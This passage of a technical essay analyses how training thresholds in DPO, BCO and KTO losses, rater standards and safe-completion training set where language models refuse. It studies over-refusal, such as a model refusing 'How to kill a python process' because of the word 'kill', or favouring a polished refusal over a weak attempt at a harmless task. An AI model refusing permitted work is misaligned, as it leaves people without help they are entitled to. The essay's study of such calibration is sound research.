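| Tool | Unsafe answers flagged | Safe answers flagged | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 59% | 5.5% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 87% | 10.7% | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Perspective API | 11% | 5.3% | 0.4 | 1.4 |
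| OpenAI Moderation API | 5% | 0.2% | 1.2 | 2.3 |

The last two tools are both right 53% of the time. Perspective can hardly distinguish the two classes, while OpenAI's tool distinguishes them moderately well but flags almost nothing. Some of its misses may reflect a narrower definition of harm. If a developer used these tools to label the same answers for training, which answers were labeled "unsafe" would vary greatly from tool to tool.

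A rater's criterion can also shift over time as bad items become more or less common. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of cancerous blood cells, describes two opposite findings. In most experiments, people who rarely encounter a target become more reluctant to report one. Levari and colleagues found the reverse in a 2018 study. Their participants judged dots that ranged from blue to purple, and when blue dots became rare, they started calling purplish dots blue.

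Which effect appears seems to depend on whether people find out after each judgement if they were right. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, volunteers who received such feedback became more reluctant to report a rare target. Without feedback, this effect disappeared and reversed slightly, though the reversal was not statistically significant. After a block of rare targets with feedback, volunteers remained more reluctant in the next block. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of fake identity documents, likewise found that people's criteria shifted when they received explicit feedback and the two classes were unbalanced. It adds that real screeners cannot get such feedback, because they are needed only when nobody already knows the right answer.

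The same is largely true of people who rate language models. They may get an occasional quality check, as the Safe RLHF crowdworkers did when researchers inspected a tenth of their work, but nobody can tell them after each answer whether it was acceptable. If the pattern from the perception experiments carries over, their idea of a bad answer should stay the same or expand as models improve.

The possible effect on training labels is large. Imagine a rater with d′ = 2 and a model that has improved until only 10% of its answers are bad:

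| Rater's criterion | All answers marked bad | Share of those that are actually fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (more reluctant) | 13% | 46% |
| 0 (unchanged) | 23% | 63% |
| −0.5 (expanded category) | 37% | 75% |

The answers and the rater's ability to judge them are the same in all three rows. A loss that treats every label as correct would train the model on nearly three times as many "bad" examples in the last row as in the first, and most of those in the last row are acceptable answers.

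None of these prevalence experiments used answers from a language model. The closest evidence is the rise over time in "both are bad" votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber*. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* tests whether changes in the prompts, models and voting interface explain the rise, and attributes the unexplained part to the judges. That part could also include unmeasured changes, such as harder questions from more experienced users. Even if the judges' standards did rise, the reason may be that bad answers became rarer or that the judges had seen better ones elsewhere. Researchers could separate these explanations by putting the same answers in two labelling queues, one with many bad answers and one with few, and comparing the verdicts.

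## The zero point in losses that judge one answer at a time

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down fixes the direction in which training moves an answer's probability, and the acceptability threshold affects how hard training pushes. In DPO, each answer's implicit reward r (with β included) serves as the threshold for the other answer in the pair. For an answer that arrives alone, the threshold has to come from somewhere else, and three losses take it from three different places:

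| Loss | Acceptability threshold | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Plain binary cross-entropy | 0 | The reference model, for which every output has r = 0 |
| BCO | δ | The midpoint between the mean reward of good outputs and that of bad outputs, kept as a moving average |
| KTO | βz0 | An estimate of how far the policy has drifted, never below zero |

Binary cross-entropy is the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier. If training starts from the reference model, all three thresholds begin at zero and separate only as the policy changes.

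With a threshold of zero, an answer counts as acceptable if the policy is more likely to write it than the reference model is. An answer that the reference model writes once in a million attempts and the policy writes twice in a million therefore counts as acceptable, although hardly any user will ever see it. An excellent answer that the policy writes 40% of the time counts as unacceptable if the reference model writes it 41% of the time.

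### Why BCO uses a midpoint

Jung and colleagues chose δ by asking which threshold brings the single-answer loss closest to the DPO loss. Take a good answer and a bad answer to the same prompt. Let a = r_w − δ be the margin by which the good one clears the threshold, and b = δ − r_l the margin by which the bad one falls short. Since −log σ(t) = log(1 + e^−t), the two single-answer losses add up to

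log(1 + e^−a) + log(1 + e^−b) = log(1 + e^−(a+b) + e^−a + e^−b)

The DPO loss on the same pair is log(1 + e^−(a+b)), which doesn't depend on δ because a + b = r_w − r_l. The single-answer loss has two extra positive terms inside the logarithm, e^−a and e^−b, so it is larger than the DPO loss at every threshold.

The threshold does change the size of the excess. The product of the two extra terms is e^−(a+b), which doesn't depend on δ, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. That requires a = b, which gives

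δ = (r_w + r_l) / 2

For the earlier pair with rewards of −2 and −3, moving the threshold from zero to their midpoint, −2.5, cuts the total of the two losses from 2.18 to 0.95. When the threshold is at the midpoint, the total depends only on the gap between the two rewards, as in DPO.

BCO's data contain no pairs, so it sets its threshold, δ, halfway between the average reward of the good outputs and that of the bad ones. The proof uses each pair's own midpoint, so it covers a slightly different case from the method. To keep δ stable, BCO updates it with a weighted average of the old value and the latest batch's midpoint. If good and bad rewards both follow bell curves, the single threshold that minimises the average of the extra terms is the midpoint plus a quarter of the difference between the two variances (bad minus good). BCO's δ is therefore the best choice when the two groups are equally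 spread out, and slightly too low when the bad outputs vary more.

A tighter bound doesn't guarantee a better model either. Even at the midpoint, the example's loss is three times the DPO loss, and Jung and colleagues list as a limitation that lowering the upper bound may not lower the DPO loss.

### What z0 is in theory and in practice

Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against everything the policy might have written. Their reference point z0 is the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's answers to the prompt, which is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

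Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model writes each half the time. Training raises the good one to 80%. With β = 1, the good answer's reward is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and the bad one's is ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. The average reward over the policy's outputs is now 0.19, which is z0. The average over the reference model's outputs is −0.22, which is also BCO's midpoint. The signs differ because the first average is a KL divergence, which is never negative, and the second is minus another KL divergence, so it is never positive.

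An exact z0 would also rise as training succeeds. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) works through a two-outcome case in an appendix on training a yes-or-no classifier with KTO. If the policy gives the good answer probability p, that answer's margin over z0 is (1 − p) log [p / (1 − p)]. The margin is 0.28 at p = 0.8 but only 0.05 at p = 0.99, because z0 is an average over the policy's own answers, and nearly all of them are then the good answer.

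Computing z0 exactly would mean sampling many answers from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO instead estimates it from a small batch of prompts and answers. It pairs each prompt with the next prompt's answer, averages the log ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. If four pairs have log ratios of 3, −1, 2 and 0, the estimate is 1, and with β = 0.1 the threshold is 0.1. If the ratios are −4, 1, −3 and 2, the average is −1 and the threshold is zero. Every answer in the batch gets the same threshold.

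Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matched answers because people often picked those to be clearly good or clearly bad, which makes their rewards unusually large. But the theory requires typical answers to the prompt, and mismatched answers can be very unlikely ones, such as a poem in reply to a Python question. The average reward of mismatched answers can be negative because a policy may learn to avoid a bad answer whatever the prompt. Replacing negative averages with zero biases the estimate upwards. If batch averages are normally distributed around zero, their mean after this step is about 0.4 standard deviations above zero.

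KTO treats z0, its reference point, as a constant when it calculates each update, so the updates don't directly optimize z0. The reference point only determines which rewards fall on the steep part of the sigmoid.

### The label sets the direction, the threshold the strength

The strength of the push on an answer is the slope of its loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as r changes. For a good answer, the upward pushes are

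cross-entropy: σ(threshold − r)

KTO: σ(r − threshold) × σ(threshold − r)

For a bad answer, both losses push downwards. The cross-entropy push is σ(r − threshold), and the KTO push is the same product as before. These formulas omit the weights that KTO can give to each label. None of the expressions ever changes sign, so a good answer already above the threshold still gets an upward push, and a bad one far below it still gets a downward push.

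Consider a good answer with r = −0.1, slightly less likely than under the reference model:

| Threshold | Position of the answer | Cross-entropy push | KTO push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 below | 0.525 | 0.249 |
| −0.2 | 0.1 above | 0.475 | 0.249 |
| +0.3 | 0.4 below | 0.599 | 0.240 |

Plain cross-entropy allows only the threshold in the first row. BCO's δ could take any of the three values, and KTO's rule against negative estimates excludes −0.2. Raising the threshold from −0.2 to +0.3 increases the cross-entropy push by about a quarter and reduces the KTO push by 4%. Crossing the threshold has no special effect on either push.

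The two losses differ much more when rewards are large, as they can be for long answers. With β = 0.1, a 400-token answer has a reward of about −4 if each of its tokens becomes 10% less likely.

| Good answer's position | Cross-entropy push | KTO push |
|---|---|---|
| 4 below the threshold | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 2 below | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| At the threshold | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 above | 0.119 | 0.105 |
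| 4 above | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Cross-entropy gives the largest updates to answers far on the wrong side of the threshold, whereas KTO gives the largest updates to answers at the threshold and almost ignores both extremes. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an answer's effect on the update vanishes as its reward goes to plus or minus infinity. They think this may help, because a "good" answer that the policy has made extremely unlikely may be mislabelled, like the wrong dose that counted as good because the other dose was worse. But KTO may also neglect correctly labelled answers that are hard to learn, so they suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. A lower β shrinks every reward for a given change in probability, which moves extreme answers back towards the steep part of the curve. Jung and colleagues prefer cross-entropy for anyone who wants to treat all examples equally.

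The threshold also controls the balance between raising good answers and lowering bad ones. For the pair with rewards of −2 and −3, cross-entropy with a threshold of zero pushes the good answer up with a strength of 0.88 and the bad one down with a strength of 0.05, a ratio of nearly 19 to 1. With the threshold at −2.5, both pushes are 0.38. A threshold fixed at zero therefore counteracts a shared fall in rewards below zero, because the upward pushes grow and the downward ones fade. With the same threshold, KTO pushes the good answer up by only 0.10 and the bad one down by 0.05, so it pulls the good answer back toward zero less strongly but also does little to separate the two.

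### The dispute over negative thresholds

Jung and colleagues argue that this pull toward the reference model limits KTO. If the data resemble what the reference model would write, the average reward over the data must fall below zero as the policy changes, for the reason the two-answer example showed. A threshold that can't fall with it keeps the policy close to the reference model.

Their measurements fit this account. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with KTO on Capybara, a dataset of conversations, the estimate of z0 soon fell to zero. KTO then differed from plain cross-entropy only in how much weight its gradient gave each answer. Both ended with a small divergence from the reference model, while BCO reached about the same larger divergence as DPO. Answer lengths followed the same pattern. After training on Capybara, Llama-3.2-3B wrote 417 tokens on average with BCO and 387 with DPO, but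 324 with plain cross-entropy and 323 with KTO.

Ethayarajh and colleagues had predicted that z0 would quickly collapse towards zero if supervised fine-tuning came first and used the same good answers. They advise developers in that position to set z0 to zero and save the computation. Jung and colleagues did fine-tune on the preferred answers first, so their result applies to that common set-up, and z0 may behave differently when the earlier fine-tuning used other data.

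KTO and BCO also differ on what the threshold should represent. KTO defines it as a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so replacing a negative estimate with zero is faithful to that definition. BCO's objection is to the definition itself, because it averages over the policy's outputs while the loss judges outputs from a dataset. I find BCO's argument stronger as an account of the optimisation, since the balance of pushes depends on where the training examples lie. KTO's definition is the more plausible description of how people judge answers, if they compare each answer with the model's usual ones.

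### What changes when the threshold moves

Two sets of experiments remove KTO's threshold, or a substitute for it, and report exact scores:

| Training run | Measure | Threshold fixed at zero | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO, Zephyr model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 49.5 | 53.5 |
| KTO, Zephyr model | BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 49.0 | 52.6 |
| ELBO-KTO, β = 0.2, faster learning | Win rate | 55.5 | 64.8 |
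| ELBO-KTO, β = 0.2, slower learning | Win rate | 57.4 | 64.7 |
| ELBO-KTO, β = 0.1, slower learning | Win rate | 60.6 | 65.9 |

The first two rows come from Ethayarajh and colleagues, who trained for one pass over UltraFeedback. Removing z0 barely changed the scores on the other two benchmarks, MMLU (58.6 to 58.5) and HumanEval (30.9 to 30.7). GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A drop of 4 points is therefore probably real, but the evidence for it isn't strong.

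ELBO-KTO adapts KTO to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several rounds. Because nobody can calculate the exact probability of such a model's answer, *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower bound estimated by random masking. Estimating z0 for each prompt would take too much computation, so the paper replaces it with the average reward of the batch's own matched answers, which needs no extra computation and can be negative. When good and bad answers are equally common in a batch, this average equals the batch's BCO midpoint. Using the batch average raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 5 to 9 points, as scored by an automated judge.

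Jindal and colleagues explain the gain by saying that centring keeps rewards on the steep part of the sigmoid and cancels some of the random error in the estimates. They prove that no other threshold shared by the whole batch cancels more. But their proof also shows that the batch average plus any constant cancels just as much, so noise reduction can't be the reason to put the threshold at the average rather than, say, one unit higher. The noise reduction is probably small too. With separate random draws for each answer and batches of eight, as in these runs, their formula implies that subtracting the average removes an eighth of the variance. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the threshold's position.

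Jung and colleagues compared BCO's shift δ with a threshold fixed at zero on UltraFeedback and Capybara. With the threshold at zero, which is plain cross-entropy, the trained model always beat the supervised model but generally fell short of DPO. Adding the shift brought BCO roughly level with DPO and shrank the extra terms in the bound, as the derivation predicts. The win rates come from GPT-4o's judgments, and the models that did better also wrote longer answers. GPT-4o was instructed not to favour longer answers, but such a preference could still account for part of the gain.

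Another result from Ethayarajh and colleagues seems to contradict BCO's success. Replacing KTO's sigmoid with its logarithm, which gives it the cross-entropy push, cut GSM8K from 53.5 to 42.5 and BBH from 52.6 to 43.2. These drops are much larger than those from removing z0. The balance of pushes suggests that cross-entropy pushes hard when rewards drift below a fixed threshold, so it needs a moving one more than KTO's sigmoid does. The papers also used different models and tests, which may explain the difference. Testing both shapes of push with all three thresholds on a single model would show which explanation is right.

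These experiments measured general quality by testing mathematics, reasoning and whether a judge preferred an answer. None counted refusals of harmless and harmful requests separately. A threshold that improves a GSM8K score by 4 points could make the model stricter, more lenient or neither.

### One threshold for every prompt

All three losses apply the same threshold to every prompt at a given step, which fails for the earlier birthday poems (true rewards of 2 and 1) and medicine doses (−1 and −2). Suppose these are the only possible answers, the reference model writes both answers to each prompt equally often, and β = 1. Then β log Z(x), the true reward minus the implicit reward at the optimum, is 1.62 for the poem prompt and −1.38 for the dose prompt, so both prompts have implicit rewards of 0.38 and −0.62. No single threshold can accept both poems and reject both doses, because the first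 requires a threshold below −0.62 and the second requires one above 0.38.

The quantity β log Z(x) is a kind of average of the rewards that the reference model's answers would earn on the prompt, weighted toward the best ones. An implicit reward of zero therefore marks an answer about as good as the reference model's better attempts, which is a high standard for writing poems but a very low one for recommending drug doses.

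*Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (2026) starts from the same observation for image generators, where the ideal threshold depends on the prompt. In practice it uses one threshold for all prompts, a percentile of all the scores (typically the median), and marks every image at or above it as desirable. With the median, half the training images count as good regardless of the collection's quality. A mediocre image for an easy prompt can also count as good while the best available image for a hard prompt counts as bad.

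Recent uses of KTO mostly keep a shared threshold as well. *Bathys* (2026), which trains agents for long web searches, and *ToolRec* (2026), which suggests queries to users of phone assistants, both define the reference point z0 as the average divergence over the whole dataset. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) defines it as a divergence for the individual prompt, as KTO's theory does. *LaneRoPE* (2026), a method for generating several lines of reasoning in parallel, drops z0 because of the computation it requires. It also replaces the flat lower end of the sigmoid with a straight line, so the push no longer fades for answers far on the wrong side of the threshold. Both changes bring KTO closer to plain cross-entropy with a threshold of zero.

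Some methods give each prompt its own zero point. *GIFT* (2025) samples several answers to a prompt from the current policy, subtracts the group's average implicit reward from each answer's implicit reward, and divides by the standard deviation. It normalizes the scores from a reward model or an answer checker in the same way, then trains the policy so that the two sets of numbers match. Subtracting the average cancels any constant that depends only on the prompt, including β log Z(x). The method needs a group of scored answers for every prompt, so a single thumbs-up from a user isn't enough.

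*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) removes the unknown constant in another way. It replaces an answer's reward with its rank q, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If scores have no ties, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, and Z becomes the average of e^(q/β) over that range:

Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

β log Z is the same for all prompts, so training can fit the implicit reward of a single answer directly to q − β log Z. With β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so training aims to make an answer likelier if it ranks above the 77th percentile of the reference model's answers and less likely if it ranks below. With β = 1, the threshold is the 54th percentile. Developers choose β to limit drift from the reference model, but it also determines how high an answer must rank for training to make it likelier.

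Both methods make prompts comparable by judging each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. If every answer about the medicine dose is wrong, the least dangerous one still ranks near the top, and training makes it more likely. Applying an absolute standard to each prompt requires a reward whose zero separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, such as a reward from raters who can reject every answer. The right threshold on the implicit reward scale is then −β log Z(x), which is −1.62 for the poem prompt, where both answers pass, and 1.38 for the dose prompt, where both fail.

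Direct reward optimisation (DRO) comes close to this by training a second network to estimate β log Z(x) for each prompt while it fits the policy to numerical rewards. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) aims to get the same benefit without the second network. β log Z(x) is hard to estimate accurately because Z(x) averages exp(r/β) over answers. With β = 0.1, an answer whose reward is 1 higher counts about 22,000 times as much, so a few rare, excellent answers can dominate the average. Any error in the estimate moves that prompt's threshold by the same amount.

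## How a line between outputs becomes a decision to refuse

The acceptability threshold exists only in the training loss. After training, the model generates text token by token from its learned probabilities, without checking the finished answer against a threshold. A refusal is one kind of answer it can generate, so how strict the model is depends on how training has divided probability between refusals and compliant answers.

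### Refusal as a competing answer

Take one refusal and one compliant answer to the same request. The formula for the best policy gives each of them the probability π_ref × exp(r/β) / Z(x), where r is the reward that training maximises, as distinct from the implicit reward. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z(x), and taking logarithms gives

log-odds of refusing = log-odds of refusing under the reference model + [r(refuse) − r(comply)] / β

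The log-odds of an event with probability p are log [p / (1 − p)], which is zero when p is 50% and negative when p is lower. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives a family of safety losses from the same ratio and adds a term for a fixed penalty C on unsafe answers.

Suppose the reference model refuses a certain request 1% of the time, which is a log-odds of −4.6, and β = 0.1:

| Reward gap in favour of refusing | Log-odds after training | Refusal rate |
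|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 0.2 | −2.6 | 7% |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 97% |

At a gap of 0.2, refusing already earns more reward, yet the model complies 93% of the time because it starts from a reference model that rarely refuses. It refuses half the time when the gap reaches 0.46. That gap would have been 0.22 if the reference model had refused 10% of the time, and 0.69 if it had refused 0.1% of the time. Two developers who train on the same reward with the same β can therefore get models that differ in strictness because their supervised fine-tuning differed.

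The reference model's refusal rate also varies from request to request, so a trained model can inherit over-refusal. Suppose the reference model refuses "How to kill a python process" 30% of the time because of the word "kill". If the reward favours helping by 0.1, the trained model still refuses 14% of the time, and the gap must reach 0.375 to bring refusals below 1%. *Refuse without Refusal* identifies one way a reference model can come to over-refuse. Safety-tuning examples usually contain a stock refusal sentence followed by a reason. The stock sentence led models to rely on surface cues such as the word "shoot", which also appears in "Where can I shoot a good photo?" Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and kept safety about the same.

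The coefficient β controls how abrupt the line is. With the same 1% starting point:

| β | Gap for 10% refusals | Gap for 50% | Gap for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.40 |

A small β makes the change from answering to refusing nearly abrupt, while a large β makes it gradual, with a wide range of requests that the model refuses on some attempts and answers on others. A larger β also shifts the point at which the model refuses half the time, because it penalizes moving away from the starting model more heavily.

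In signal detection terms, a gradual line has the same effect as a sharp line with noisier evidence. Suppose the reward gaps for harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves with peaks 0.6 apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. With a sharp line, d′ would be 2. If the reference model starts from the same refusal rate on every request, random sampling lowers d′ to about 1.7 with β = 0.1 and to about 0.6 with β = 0.5. A developer can remove most of this randomness by having the model always choose the most likely next token.

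Models can refuse in many wordings and comply in many more, so r(refuse) and r(comply) are each a kind of average over the reference model's answers of that type. This average is β times the logarithm of the mean of exp(r/β), which gives the most weight to the answers with the highest r. Suppose r is 0.5 for every refusal and 0 for every compliant answer. With β = 0.1 and the usual starting refusal rate of 1%, the model refuses 60% of the time. If one in a hundred compliant answers is instead a careful one with r = 0.5, the refusal rate falls to 38%, even though the refusals and the other compliant answers have not changed.

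### Which comparisons set the refusal threshold

The decision to refuse is a choice between two answers to the same prompt, so it depends only on the difference between their rewards. Comparisons don't fix a zero point for each prompt's rewards, but comparing a refusal with a compliant answer measures the difference that the formula uses.

Under the Bradley–Terry model the gap is the log-odds of a rater preferring the refusal. Training then divides this number by β, which for β = 0.1 means raising the raters' odds to the tenth power. From a reference model that refuses 1% of the time, the results are

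| Raters who prefer the refusal | Refusal rate of the trained model |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 55% | 7% |
| 60% | 37% |
| 65% | 83% |
| 70% | 98% |

The trained model's behavior is more lopsided than the raters' split. The model nearly always complies when 55% of raters favor refusing, but nearly always refuses when 70% do. Around 61%, a shift of a few points in the raters' opinion changes what most users see.

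When both answers in every training pair are compliant, the DPO loss doesn't determine how often the model refuses. Suppose the reference model gives a good compliant answer 49.5% of the time, a poor one 49.5% of the time, and refuses the remaining 1%. After training on pairs in which the good answer is preferred, the policy might give the two answers 66% and 33% of the time and refuse 1%, or give them 20% and 10% of the time and refuse 70%. The good answer is twice as likely as the poor one in both cases, so the loss is identical. In a real training run, the outcome isn't random, because all answers share the same network weights, but the loss doesn't rule out the second policy.

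Even when pairs contain refusals, they locate the threshold only relative to the compliant answers in the data. A refusal works much like the "reject all" button in Rho and Lee's reward model, except that the model being trained can write it and its quality varies. If every compliant answer about a child's medicine gives a wrong dose, the refusals should win, but the model may then learn to refuse such questions even when it could have given the right dose. If refusals win every pair in the dataset, training on those pairs pushes the refusal rate up without indicating where it should stop.

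Losses that judge one answer at a time reach the same decision by a less direct route. By the definition of the implicit reward, any policy satisfies

log-odds of refusing = log-odds under the reference model + [implicit reward of refusing − implicit reward of complying] / β

whether or not training has reached the optimum. The acceptability threshold is absent from this equation and matters only through the strength of the pushes during training. Consider a harmful request with a refusal marked good and a compliant answer marked bad, both with an implicit reward of zero, and a cross-entropy loss:

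| Acceptability threshold | Upward push on the refusal | Downward push on the compliant answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The two pushes add up to 1 in every row, so the gap between the refusal and the dangerous answer widens at the same rate in each. But making the refusal more likely takes probability from all other answers, while making one dangerous answer less likely frees probability that may go to another. A higher acceptability threshold should therefore make the model refuse more when the good examples are mostly refusals, and comply more when they are mostly helpful answers.

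### Lines between requests and lines between outputs

Conventional refusal training scores outputs, but it rewards a model for refusing the right requests, so in effect its line separates requests, not outputs. All compliant answers to a forbidden request count as equally wrong, no matter how much they reveal.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can fail in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two versions of a question about the battery, current and wiring needed to ignite a pyrogen (a material common in fireworks) from a distance. One version read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other opened by asking how to light a pyrogen at a distance, and o3 replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Both versions asked for the same information, so a full answer to either would be equally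 dangerous.

A line between outputs avoids this inconsistency, but the wording of a request is still evidence about the person who wrote it. Someone who writes "I want to blow up this building" is more likely to misuse even general information. OpenAI's revised policy therefore keeps a request-level line for that case. The model should refuse a user who clearly intends harm, even if it would give other people the same facts.

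### Safe-completion training

OpenAI introduced its output-centred method, safe-completion training, with GPT-5 in August 2025. In the first of two stages, supervised fine-tuning, a reasoning model receives each prompt together with the written policy for that category of risk. It reasons about the policy, then answers directly, gives general guidance without operational detail, or declines with a short reason and constructive alternatives. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The model being trained then learns from the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, with the policy text removed.

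In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each answer earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0, full compliance with the policy has 1, and mild or borderline violations fall in between. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting a safe alternative. A high score on either kind is enough.

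The log-odds formula shows what this changes. Suppose a reference model has four ways to respond to a dual-use question, one with both legitimate and harmful applications. Let the full answer have a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.2. The other three are completely safe, with a helpfulness of 0.6 for general guidance, 0.4 for a refusal with alternatives and 0.05 for a flat refusal. With β = 0.1, the best policies under a request-level reward (1 for the right decision, 0 for the wrong one) and under the product are

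| Response | Reference model | Request judged harmless | Request judged harmful | Helpfulness × safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 80% | 84% | under 0.1% | 9% |
| General guidance | 15% | 16% | under 0.1% | 88% |
| Refusal with alternatives | 4% | about 0% | 80% | 3% |
| Flat refusal | 1% | about 0% | 20% | about 0% |

Under the request-level reward, the model's response depends on a single judgement about the request, and a small change of wording can move the model from one column to the next. The product makes general guidance the usual response without requiring that judgement.

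Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly adhering to the safety policy. Multiplying helpfulness by safety enforces the policy strictly only when the safety score is 0. A full answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.7 earns 0.7, more than the 0.6 earned by perfectly safe general guidance. In general, the full answer earns more whenever its safety score exceeds the best safe alternative's helpfulness divided by the full answer's helpfulness. Here that threshold is 0.6, but it would be 0.4 if the only alternative were the refusal, which earns 0.4. The safety standard for a full answer therefore rises as the alternatives get better, and it is lowest on topics where the model has nothing else useful to offer.

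Rewarding good refusals also makes refusing more competitive. Raising a refusal's reward from 0.05 to 0.4 multiplies its odds by 33 when β = 0.1. On an ordinary harmless request, a full answer should still score much higher than a refusal. But if the model is bad at a harmless task, a gracious refusal might score higher than its attempt.

### What the comparison with refusal training found

The cleanest evidence comes from comparing a refusal-trained version and a safe-completion version of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The two differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared their answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share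 of answers with the worst safety rating was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

Automated grading gave similar results on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. Safety improved on dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on benign and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by wider margins (9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones), but the two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability.

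GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Simply counting safe and unsafe answers would not show this improvement, because a vague hint and a working protocol would count as the same error.

The helpfulness results can't show whether safe-completion training moved the refusal threshold, because none of them is a false-alarm rate. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion version in the controlled comparison scored over one point higher on a scale from 1 to 4. The scale gives a flat refusal 1, safety education 2, and useful alternatives or partial help 3, so a model could gain a point or more by refusing the same requests more helpfully. The average covers only answers the grader called safe, so the two models are scored on different sets of answers.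 On benign prompts, where over-refusal would show up, the gains were statistically significant but small.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the boundary between refused and answered requests where it is and aims only to improve the refusals, by steering the model towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Safe completions in current system cards

OpenAI still organises its safety reports around this idea. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the safe-completion rate as its main measure for difficult prompts, and the October *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, for GPT-6.1 Terra, has separate sections on safe completions for chat, for users under 18 and for agents. An answer counts as a safe completion if neither the text nor the model's actions break the policy. A flat refusal also counts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

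The Astra card therefore also plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 in both. If every reply were either a refusal or a full answer, moving the threshold alone couldn't improve both. If replies can also help partially, better partial help can improve both even if the model recognises harmful requests no more accurately. The prompts come from cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates are a poor estimate of those in ordinary traffic. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across cards because its policies and graders change.

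Developers still use request-level lines alongside the output-level one. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusal boundary can be stricter for users flagged as potentially high-risk, and it applies stricter limits on some topics for users under 18. Mowshowitz relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI adjusted those two models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after they became less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).

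Such a boundary can move a long way in a short time. In outside testing described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening when run without OpenAI's separate biological classifiers. After SecureBio reported this, an updated variant refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused all along, so users would have seen refusals before and after the update. The refusal rate on harmful requests alone can't show whether the update made the model stricter about biology in general or better at recognising this kind of request.

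### Several thresholds in place of one

When refusing and answering in full are the only options, one threshold separates them. Each further option can add another. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with refusal as the zero point:

| Response | If the request is harmless | If it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | −10 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | −1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the request is harmful. If the model can choose only between the first and last rows, a full answer is worth 1 − 11p on average, so the model should refuse once p exceeds about 9%. General guidance is worth 0.6 − 1.6p, which is better than a full answer once p exceeds about 4% and better than refusal until p reaches 37.5%. Adding this option therefore replaces the single threshold at 9% with two. The model becomes more careful with requests between 4% and 9%, which now get guidance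 instead of a full answer, and more helpful with those between 9% and 37.5%, which now get guidance instead of a refusal.

If the model can also ask a clarifying question, there is another range in which asking is the best choice. Suppose that asking reduces the value of the exchange by 0.1 for a harmless user because of the time and annoyance, that 90% of harmless users then give a convincing explanation, and that 25% of harmful users lie convincingly. If the model answers in full after a convincing reply and refuses otherwise, asking is worth 0.8 with a harmless user and −2.5 with a harmful one. The best policy is then to answer in full when the probability that the user is harmful is at most 2.6%, ask between there and 12%, give general guidance up to 37.5%, and refuse above that.

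Asking the user a question gathers evidence, so it can improve sensitivity, whereas general guidance only limits the damage from uncertainty. The benefit depends on how well harmful users lie. If half of them lie convincingly, asking is the best option only between 3.8% and 4.8%, a range too narrow to matter much. OpenAI's three modes do not include asking a question, but Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of system prompts includes it among its six types of reply.

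### The difficulty of labelling and auditing graded answers

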